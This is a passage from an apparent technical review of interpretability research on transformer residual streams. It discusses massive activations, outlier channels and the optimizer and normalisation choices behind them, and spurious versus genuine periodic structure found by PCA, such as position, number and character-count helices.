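*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the spike to one early layer, but attributes part of it to normalisation, which fixes the vector's length and then multiplies each channel by a learned scale. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, these scales enlarge the first token far more than other tokens, and the feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* folds the learned scales into the weight matrices that follow, as TransformerLens's older loader does, so the two papers are partly dividing up the same computation differently. They still disagree on whether one layer is always enough, because the earlier paper finds that two blocks write the spike in Qwen2.5 7B.

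*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. The quadratic formula assumes that SiLU barely changes its input. Mao and colleagues compared the vectors before and after SiLU at the first token in six models. Only LLaMA-2-7B, the model used in the original derivation, came close to meeting the assumption, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. The similarity was 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

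One proposal is that a single channel of the feed-forward block's input controls the spike. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is channel 894. In one example it had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. With random vectors as input, moving the largest value into channel 894 made the block's output spike, but moving it into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not. This is a good control because the inputs contain the same numbers and differ only in the position of the largest one.

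Their mathematics also leads to a quadratic. As the value x in the controlling channel grows, SiLU reduces negative inputs to nearly zero and leaves positive ones nearly unchanged, and the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one hidden unit supplies almost all of that vector. The original assumption may therefore fail for the hidden units as a whole but still hold for the few that produce the spike. If so, the idea of a quadratic amplifier is still sound, but its derivation needs to be corrected.

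It is less clear whether one channel controls the spike. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. A strongly negative value in the channel can therefore remove the spike and weaken the sink. But the sink doesn't need the channel's usual large value, so the other channels must be able to sustain it.

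### Whether models need spikes

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested the idea that spikes arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. Vemula built models whose blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream but can only add to a protected stream, and the model predicts from the protected stream alone. A large value at the first token still appeared in the protected stream. In the 290-million-parameter version, the most prominent channel was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised this ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the model relies on the feature and recreates it in whichever stream it uses for prediction.

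The experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests. In the standard model of the same size, the most prominent channel was only 1.01 times as large at the first token as elsewhere, so the baseline had an outlier channel but not the spike that the new design was supposed to remove. The protected stream also receives a transformed copy of the scratch stream, and at the start of training the transformation leaves that copy unchanged. The same channel stands out in both streams, so the large value in the protected stream may have come from the scratch stream. Attention still reads the scratch stream through normalisation, so the account in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* would predict spikes in that stream anyway. Vemula also trained each version only once.

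Intervening on trained models gives stronger evidence that they depend on spikes. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three largest channels at zero or at their median throughout the network. In Llama-3-8B, the average attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while tokens' attention to themselves and to the previous token hardly changed. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the same intervention left the attention sinks intact. Yet the loss of all three models rose sharply, from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1. Doing the same to random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18.

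The random channels in Li's test are a poor control because they hold ordinary values, so fixing them barely changes the vector. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) enlarged the largest channel in a small model during training and found that further training pulled it back more strongly than it did a random channel. This suggested a mechanism specific to the spike. But when they enlarged the top 16 channels together, raising the vector's overall size by the same amount, training removed 71% of the excess, close to the 73% it removed when they enlarged the largest channel alone. A matched control for Li's test would shift the vector by the same length in some other direction.

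A trained model can depend on a spike that it would not have needed if it had been trained differently. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained pairs of Pythia-410M models with and without a gate on the attention output. The gate multiplies each value by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so a head can reduce its own output without sending attention to a sink. With the gate, the peak activation fell from 643.0 to 157.4, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 29.53 to 27.99. In a pair of 1-billion-parameter Qwen models, the largest value fell from 17,536 to 378. Sun, Chen and colleagues had prevented spikes in GPT-2 another way, by adding learned keys and values to attention as biases, but Owen and colleagues found that this failed in some other cases.

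Spikes may also help during training. Gradients from the many later tokens that attend to a sink add up there. Normalisation divides these gradients by the size of the sink token's vector, so a larger vector receives a smaller gradient. When McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the size of the whole vector, as expected. Removing the largest channel changed that size by only about 5%, so no single channel was essential to the effect in their small model.

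Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights during training, limits how large spikes grow. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength. This fits the peak of 12,275 that Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed without weight decay.

No single label fully describes massive activations. Training produces them. In the ungated Pythia model that Kim and colleagues trained, the average peak across layers rose from 8.7 to 320 during training. Their size depends largely on the model's design and the optimizer. "Architectural artifact" is the best single term because they carry almost no information about the text, but many trained models can't work without them.

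### How to recognise a massive activation

An auditor can use the mechanism to check five things: position, channel, constancy, ratios and depth. The largest values should be at the first token and, in some models, also at early punctuation. If the auditor replaces the first word, the largest values should still be at the first position. This is a better test than changing the rest of the text.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the first token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector doesn't depend on the later text. If the code adds the same start token to every prompt, as many libraries do, the vector at that position will be the same every time except for rounding, in any model, with or without a spike. Sun, Chen and colleagues left out the special start token by default, so the small variation they measured is informative.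 An auditor should vary the first token before concluding that a value is constant.

The same few channels should spike on every text, and independent recordings of the same model should agree on which ones. Li found channels 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama 3 8B, as did Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Li also found channels 130, 357 and 966 in the standard Pythia-410m, as did McClendon and colleagues. Such agreement makes a recording bug unlikely. But the channel numbers don't carry over to other training runs. McClendon and colleagues examined two more Pythia-410m models trained from different random seeds, and the three models had none of their top three channels in common. In the standard run, the eventual top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

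When two or more channels spike, the ratio between any two of them should be nearly the same at every spiking token. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the size of the spike. A bug that corrupts a few values probably wouldn't preserve their ratios.

The values should jump at one or two early blocks, stay level, and drop near the end. Some models don't follow this pattern. Owen and colleagues report that the values in Falcon-2-11B climb in several steps. In hybrid models, which mix standard attention with a linear form that takes less compute, the token with the largest value changes more often from one layer to the next.

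Size is the least reliable criterion. Small models often show the same pattern without reaching a magnitude of 100, so some studies use the ratio of the largest value to the median instead. That ratio can rise during training even as the largest value shrinks, if the median falls faster. Reporting both the ratio and the largest value is safer.

### What one token does to an average, a cosine and a principal component

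In this hypothetical example, a prompt has 100 tokens and the model has 4,096 channels. The ordinary values are independent and random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their median magnitude is therefore 0.2, as in LLaMA2-7B, and an ordinary token's vector has a length of about 19. The first token differs only in two channels, where values of 2,622 and −1,547 give its vector a length of 3,044. The data contain no other structure. The table shows what an analyst would measure with and without the first token.

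| Statistic | With the first token | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt's average vector | 30.5 | 1.9 |
| Cosine between the averages of two unrelated prompts | 0.996 | About 0 |
| Variance along the first principal component | 99.6% | About 1.4% |
| Participation ratio (effective dimensions) | 1.01 | About 96 |

The spikes contribute 26 and −15 to the average, while the other channels' averages are only about 0.03 in magnitude. Any two prompts therefore look nearly identical, and an analyst might conclude that the model represents unrelated topics in the same way. Even with prompts of 1,000 tokens each, the cosine similarity would be 0.96.

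The average also depends on prompt length. A spike of 2,622 adds about 52 to the average over a 50-token prompt and about 26 over a 100-token prompt. A probe on averaged activations could therefore detect prompt length, just as it could with misplaced padding.

Subtracting the mean, normally a sensible precaution, can make unrelated tokens look similar if the mean includes the first token. The subtraction then shifts every ordinary token by the same vector of length 30, which is longer than the tokens' own vectors, so two unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.7 instead of 0. Leaving spiking tokens out of the mean avoids this. In models like LLaMA2-7B, those include early punctuation as well as the first token.

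Spikes can also make a probe fail. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next token from their two Qwen models. In layers 8 to 28 of the model with large spikes, the probes did worse than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, while probes on the gated model did far better. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers rescaled every channel to a common spread. Rescaling doesn't change what a linear probe can express, so this suggests that the spikes had not destroyed the information. The smaller gap that remained in layers 8 to 17 vanished when they left out the first token.

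## Channels that are large for every token

Unlike massive activations, outlier channels are unusually large at almost every token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that channel 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B spikes at the first token and is also large at most others. The question of why a single channel should stand out at all comes before the question of what it represents.

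### The rotation argument

Suppose we rotate the residual stream by a random rotation matrix R, so that every vector h becomes Rh. A block reads the stream through a weight matrix W. If we replace W by WRᵀ, the block receives the same input as before:

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

We also multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, so that its output is in the new coordinates. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect normalisation that only fixes the length. If the normalisation also has learned scales, we can merge them into the next matrix before rotating. The rotated model makes the same predictions with completely different channels.

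If nothing in training favours the channels either, a large feature should point in an arbitrary direction and add only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d channels. A stream whose channels differ systematically from random directions is said to have a privileged basis. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic looked for the cause by elimination. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels exceeded a magnitude of 6 at some point in the test text.

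A fixed threshold depends on the overall scale of the activations, so they also measured kurtosis. For the channel values x of one token's vector, with mean μ,

excess kurtosis = mean((x − μ)⁴) / [mean((x − μ)²)]² − 3

The coordinates of a random direction in a large space behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, and sums of normal variables are normal, so a vector made of features in random directions should have an excess kurtosis near zero. Kurtosis raises each channel's deviation from the mean to the fourth power, which makes it very sensitive to a few large channels. If 1,279 channels have a standard deviation of 1 and one channel has a value of 20, the excess kurtosis is about 71. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the channels, at about 0.6 each, and the excess kurtosis falls to about zero. Elhage and colleagues saw the same drop when they rotated their recorded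 activations.

A high value is evidence of a privileged basis, but a value near zero doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with the channels could be normally distributed. The largest possible value is roughly the number of channels, so a wide model can score higher than a narrow one.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

The original model used LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and per-channel scales both depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does not subtract the mean and has a single scale for the whole vector. The new model performed just as well, and its activations had, if anything, slightly heavier tails.

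Other researchers had suggested that rounding was the cause. Computers lose precision when they add a small number to a large one, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate channels. With the new normalisation, the team could rotate the trained model's weights as in the argument above. If the model depended on its original axes for precision, its loss should have risen. The loss barely changed, and by much less than it did when the model was trained from a different random seed.

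Rounding might still matter while the model is learning, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read and write. Both matched the original model's loss, and neither had heavy tails in the residual stream. But in the coordinates that the blocks used, the first model's activations did have heavy tails, while the second model's had only small ones. The outliers thus follow the axes in which the blocks store their weights, and they become large only when many blocks share those axes.

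Adam, the standard optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates), was the strongest remaining candidate for the cause. Elhage and colleagues attributed the effect to it only tentatively, because an unidentified mechanism could have done the same thing.

### Replacing Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam rescales each weight's step separately:

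step for weight i = −η mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, mᵢ is a running average of the weight's gradient, vᵢ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. On the first update, all weights take steps of nearly equal size. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01. SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both equally. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 0.70 and 0.71, and Adam again takes equal steps along both axes. In the original coordinates, that combined step changes only the first weight. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike SGD's. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found that two transformers that differ only by a rotation diverge from the first iteration under Adam.

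In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale each weight's update. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about zero with SGD, even though the SGD model trained for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence for a small model. They call it conclusive, but SGD and Adam differ in more than their dependence on the axes.

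Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner control in *From Attention to Activation*. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule and rotates the step back, so the per-coordinate scaling acts along random axes. They tested it in GPT-2-type models with 130 million parameters, all with a modified softmax that lets attention heads attend to nothing. The kurtosis values below are their reported values minus three.

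| Optimizer | Learned scales in normalisation | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per channel | 227.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | One for the whole vector | 137.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (per-weight scaling without gradient averaging) | One for the whole vector | 67.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained eight times as long | One for the whole vector | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One for the whole vector | 0.0 | 26.8 |
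| OrthoAdam | One per channel | 377.9 | 26.7 |

When normalisation used a single scale for all channels, OrthoAdam, which changes the axes of Adam's scaling, removed the outliers and hardly affected perplexity. Per-channel scales brought the outliers back, even under OrthoAdam. This complicates the earlier conclusion that normalisation isn't the cause. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers don't need per-channel scales when Adam is present, but these scales can apparently produce outliers without ordinary Adam. If either cause is enough on its own, removing only one will leave the outliers in place and wrongly suggest that it wasn't a cause.

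The same study helps to separate outlier channels from massive activations. In another set of 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, the modified softmax alone reduced excess kurtosis at the first token from 512 to 172 but left it at about 140 at later tokens. OrthoAdam alone had roughly the opposite effect, leaving it at 443 at the first token and reducing it to 17 at later ones. A Llama-type model of the same size was an exception. OrthoAdam alone reduced its later-token kurtosis only from 167.0 to 166.5, and both changes were needed to reduce it to 3.9.

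The abstract's main kurtosis result, a fall from 1,657 to 3.1 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, applies to the first token. At later tokens, where outlier channels are easier to distinguish from massive activations, ordinary kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) varied the strength of Adam's scaling instead. A larger ε in the formula above weakens the scaling for weights with small gradients, and it reduced outliers in 130-million-parameter models. Running Adam-like optimizers in rotated coordinates also reduced them. Adam may still benefit from the usual axes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2025) that Adam trained transformers less well when the parameter space was randomly rotated. This is hard to reconcile with OrthoAdam's nearly unchanged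 perplexity.

### Muon and larger models

Muon, a newer optimizer, works on each weight matrix as a whole. It decomposes the averaged gradient matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. It then uses approximately UVᵀ as the update, which gives all directions about the same strength. Rotating G to RG rotates the update in the same way, to RUVᵀ, so Muon has no built-in preference for individual channels.

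*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Muon in 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-type models trained on 100 billion tokens. Most users of Muon still train the embeddings with Adam. To keep those embeddings from reintroducing outliers, Park and colleagues added a learned matrix that mixes the embedding channels.

| Optimizer and design | Excess kurtosis |
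|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for everything | 361.35 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, mixing matrix | 703.23 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, single normalisation scale | 66.69 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, both design changes | 0.04 |

Switching to Muon in the usual way barely helped. The last version had almost no outliers, and its kurtosis stayed low when the researchers extended training to one trillion tokens, but attention sinks remained. The table has no run that combines Adam with both design changes, so it can't show how much of the final result is due to Muon. Kaul and colleagues' Adam model with a single scale still had outliers, which suggests that the optimizer matters, but their model was much smaller and had no mixing matrix.

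Under Adam, outliers seem to grow with model size. Kaul and colleagues measured an excess kurtosis at later tokens of 75 in a model with 60 million parameters and 349 in one with 1.4 billion, although part of this rise may come from the greater width. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, the conference version of the 2024 study, found that a redesigned block and optimizers without per-weight scaling both reduced outliers, with tests at up to 7 billion parameters. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026), some activation measures in a 1.7-billion-parameter model were about 100 times as large with AdamW, the common variant of Adam, as with Muon and a related optimizer. That comparison covers the size of activations but doesn't test whether they line up with channels.

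Replacing Adam does not guarantee small outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimizers using the ratio of the largest channel to the median one. Muon had the lowest ratio. Shampoo had the highest, even though *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* counts it among the optimizers that respect the rotation symmetry. Higher learning rates also raised the ratio under every optimizer. The models had other sources of asymmetry, so these results don't rule out Adam as a cause of outliers.

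### What large channels may do

Like a massive activation, an outlier channel lengthens the vector, so normalisation shrinks the other channels. Qiu and colleagues propose that models use outlier channels for this purpose.

The learned normalisation scales support this idea. In one of their models, most scales were close to 1, but the scale for the outlier channel fell as low as 0.004. The channel added to the length of the vector, but this small scale almost removed it from the next block's input. In a 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, which has few massive activations, capping all values at 10 raised the loss by 0.003. Adding a learned gate after normalisation, which can scale down channels directly, cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006. The researchers used Adam throughout, so outliers can shrink without a change of optimizer.

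Their test without normalisation gave a less clear result. Replacing normalisation with DynamicTanh also shrank the outliers, but the loss rose by 0.259 at the best learning rate they tried. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no such increase in their larger models.

Rescaling could explain why a model needs a large, nearly constant component. It doesn't explain why the component lies along one channel, since a large value in any direction lengthens the vector just as much. Adam is one explanation, and per-channel scales may be another, because they can shrink a single channel but not an arbitrary direction. It is fair to call the alignment an architectural artifact, but the large value itself may still be useful.

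### Comparing models and rotating the stream

Two models can have different channel statistics just because they were trained with different optimizers. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) lists AdamW for DeepSeek-V3 and Muon for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the optimizer can differ even between models in the same family. The paper also discusses Moonlight, which was trained with Muon, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has almost the same architecture. Moonlight's activations are more similar to one another than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's are in the lowest 20 of the 26 layers compared. But the two models also differ in their tokenizers, training data and expert routing, so the optimizer may not be the cause. A convincing test needs two training runs that differ only in the optimizer.

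Outlier channels can also distort the sparse autoencoders used to compare models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers a channel that is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that channel gets a constant contribution of about 10, which outweighs the rest of its input. The latent may never fire if the weight is negative, or may fire on every token if it is positive. One model could then appear to have fewer features only because more of its autoencoder's latents were dead from the start. Subtracting the average activation removes the constant contribution.

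A random rotation is an easy control for any claim about individual channels. If one channel seems to predict whether a token belongs to computer code, a researcher can rotate the recorded activations at random, find the new coordinate that best predicts code, and repeat this a few hundred times. The original channel isn't special if the best rotated coordinates usually predict code just as well. If they do much worse, the property is aligned with that channel, though Adam or the normalisation may be the reason.

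The control can't test claims about directions in general, because rotation preserves vector lengths, cosines and the variance along each principal component. Results based on these quantities will stay the same whether or not they are meaningful. The quantities are useful for testing the code, since a cosine that changes by more than rounding error when both vectors are rotated the same way indicates a bug.

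## Waves and helices: periodic patterns, true and false

Waves and spirals are common in the principal components of residual streams. Language models arrange numbers, character counts and token positions along curves that bend back and forth, and several experiments suggest that models use these curves. But principal component analysis, the usual method for finding them, also produces waves from data that contain no cycle. The random-rotation control can't show whether a wave or spiral is meaningful.

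### How principal component analysis draws waves

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a cloud of vectors with a few directions. The first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones (Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*). When the vectors are ordered, like the tokens of a text, analysts often plot each vector's coordinate along a component against its position.

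A random walk is a useful test case because it has no cycles. It starts at zero and adds an independent random vector at every step:

x_t = x_(t−1) + ξ_t

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk of n steps in a space with far more than n dimensions. The coordinate along the k-th component is a cosine, and the component's share of the variance falls with the square of k:

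coordinate along component k ∝ cos(πkt/n)

share of variance = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

Adding up independent random steps produces the cosines. The steps contain waves of every frequency in equal strength, but a slow wave pushes the sum in one direction for longer before it reverses, so it builds up further. A wave twice as fast builds up half as far and has a quarter of the variance. PCA sorts by variance, so it puts the slowest waves first.

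Over the whole walk, the first component completes half a cycle, the second a full cycle and the third one and a half. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. In three dimensions the curve twists and could be mistaken for part of a helix. For a walk of n steps, the k-th component has period 2n/k, so the period depends on how much data the analyst collected. Each cosine also starts at a peak or a trough. If an analyst cuts 500 passages to the same length and runs PCA on each, the false wave can have the same period in all of them and line up with the start of each passage, so finding the pattern again in new text doesn't show that it is real.

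PCA still gives waves if each step of the random walk also pulls it back towards its starting point, though the variance spreads over more components. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), the paper Dyer and Kording comment on, Shinn found false oscillations in smooth signals and in signals that are shifted copies of one another. In a 2012 blog post, Konstantin gives a simple example of the second case by filling a vector with 50 random values, repeating each value five times, and making 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount with the end wrapped round to the start. PCA of the copies gives sines and cosines, although the original vector had no cycle. Because the copies wrap round, their positions form a ring, and the correlation between two positions depends only on the distance between them. Any data on a ring with that property has sines and cosines as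 its principal components.

A high share of variance in the first few components doesn't rule this out. Onatski and Wang studied the same problem in economics in *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021). In drifting data with no common factors, a few components account for nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for counting factors wrongly indicate that a few factors exist.

Transformers produce a lot of data of this kind. The residual stream is a running sum over layers, neighbouring tokens have similar activations, and the checkpoints of a training run are points along a path. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression, compared its trajectories with random walks made by shuffling the lengths of their steps and pointing each step in a random direction. In a model with 135 million parameters, the real trajectories needed 13.1 components on average to capture 99% of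 their variance, and the random walks needed 14.7. Most of the apparent simplicity would therefore appear in any running sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real trajectories needed 82.8 components and the random walks 51.3, so a random walk doesn't explain their shape.

Another solution is to look for the same event in a measurement that doesn't use PCA. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in a PCA plot of training can be artifacts. It treats the trend in its own plots as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar data showed the same trend.

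### The position helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 stores a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its input and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia found that these vectors form a helix in the smallest GPT-2, with about 90% of their variance in three dimensions. Among nine GPT-2 models, four trained by OpenAI and five at Stanford, the helix was clear in all but OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL.

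The 90% is weak evidence, since the first three principal components of a random walk explain 83% of its variance. The number of loops is more informative. If PCA had produced the helix, models with the same number of positions should all have the same number of loops, but the Stanford helices have more than OpenAI's. The periodicity also appears without PCA. Others had noticed that many individual channels of the position vectors look like sine waves, and that the cosine similarity between the vectors rises and falls with distance.

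The helix is therefore a real regularity in the weights and gives the model information about position, but it is the same for every text. A researcher who finds it in GPT-2's residual stream has rediscovered the position embedding table, and should subtract the average vector at each position before looking for cycles that depend on content.

It is not clear why the vectors form a helix. One commenter on Yedidia's post suggests that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens, because the same rotation works from every position. A straight line would store position mostly in the vector's length, which normalisation removes. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion reports testing it.

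Many newer models use rotary position encodings, which add nothing to the residual stream. Each attention head splits its queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating both the query at position m and the key at position n leaves a score that depends only on the distance between them:

score = qᵀ R(n − m) k

Here q and k are the query and key before rotation, and R(n − m) is the rotation for the distance n − m. Before the first attention block, a given token has the same vector at every position. After it, the vector can carry traces of position, because what attention mixes into a token depends on how many earlier tokens there are and how far away they are. Gibson (2025) calls these traces emergent positional embeddings. A periodic pattern in a rotary model may therefore come from position, even though the model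 has no position table.

### The number helix

Numbers are a case where the periods relate to content. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the model GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and took the Fourier transform of the residual stream after the first layer. It had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, which suit a decimal system. A wave of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one of period 10 tracks the last digit. They modelled the vector for a number a as

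h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted by regression. Each period gives a circle, and the linear term stretches the circles into what they call a generalized helix. They found similar structure in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

PCA of smooth data is very unlikely to produce the short periods. In a random walk of 100 steps, a period of 10 belongs to the twentieth component, which holds 0.15% of the variance. The period of 100 is less convincing, because the second component would have that period for almost any smooth arrangement of the numbers 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark were also wary of slow waves, and chose 100 partly because people count in tens. Their Fourier analysis was fragile too. The peak at period 2 vanished when they used 361 numbers instead of 360, because a Fourier transform tests only periods that fit a whole number of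 times into the data, and 2 doesn't fit into 361.

The interventions are much stronger evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark took an addition problem, changed its first number, and then replaced the vector at that number with the helix fitted for the original number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the original answer. At the best layer of GPT-J, copying in the original number's actual vector raised the score by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, the first nine principal components by 6.13 and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. The helix also has nine terms, so its advantage doesn't come from having more terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. One fitted to 80% of the numbers in their correct order still worked on the other 20%.

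GPT-J's mistakes also fit a representation with a period of 10. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high, so most of them had the right last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that a failure to carry caused the answers that were ten too low.

The helix doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers. For multiplying by 1.5, the principal components raised the score by 6.65 and the helix by 5.16. The proposed explanation of how the models add is also incomplete. In principle, a model can add b to a by rotating each circle of period T by b/T of a full turn, and the later layers contain a helix for the sum. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that performs the rotation, and the helix for the sum fitted Llama less well than the other two models.

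Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested a related structure in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November 2026), using questions like "What month is four months after June?" Llama 3.1 8B answered 36.3% correctly. Fine-tuning on the right answers raised this to 71.9% and sharpened the model's circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The fit of these circles (R²) rose by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. Months repeat every 12, but the circles that sharpened most were those of decimal arithmetic, which is hard to explain as a by-product of the questions or of PCA.

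Todd and colleagues then trained the model only to move its internal vectors towards perfect circles, without a loss on its answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%. But when they copied just the sharpened circle coordinates into the original model, accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had the same negligible effect. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. They see the training result as support for the earlier accounts of the circles, but that support is weaker than it looks, because the training also changed other parts of the representation, and those changes seem to have produced most of the improvement.

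### Counting characters in a line

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model has to compute whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream at each character count since the last line break. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three principal components.

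Six components hold 95% of the variance of these averages. For a random walk the figure is 91%, so neither the concentration of variance nor the twist would have been convincing without interventions. Removing the main components from an early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but not otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues then changed the count directly. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count c:

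h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This provides stronger evidence than removal does, because we can predict from the new count how the output should change.

The researchers also identified attention heads that compare the count with the line width. These heads transform the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

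As two counts move apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again. Nothing in the text repeats at that distance, even though these ripples look like a cycle. Giving each count a vector similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest would take about as many dimensions as there are counts. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the slowest of the waves that make up the similarity curve, and dropping the others leaves ripples. Gurnee and colleagues got the same effect from an idealised circle compressed into five dimensions, and from a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels the rest.

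The mathematics is the same as for Konstantin's shifted copies, but here the compression happens in the model rather than the analysis. The ripples therefore don't mean that distant counts have anything in common. The wave form may still be useful, because a single matrix can slide such a curve along itself, which is what the attention heads need. Most rippled curves, including those in the simulation, don't allow this.

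Understanding the counting heads also led the researchers to a prediction about the model's behaviour. In records of code changes, the characters "@@" can mark where to start counting. When the researchers inserted them into ordinary prose, the counting heads attended to them, which disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

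Later work found similar curves in other models. Todd and colleagues report one in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing three components sharply increased the error in line breaks, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model during training. Removing the count subspace had no effect early on but did increasing damage as the curve formed, as we would expect of a learned signal. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. It also found that automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder latents often missed their role in counting.

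As with the months, correcting the curve directly helped very little. Llama's line breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Training towards an ideal helix cut the error to 7.3, but copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model cut it only to 12.9. The removal experiment shows that Llama needs information in that subspace, but not that the distance from a perfect helix causes its errors.

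### Testing a pattern that repeats every 64 tokens

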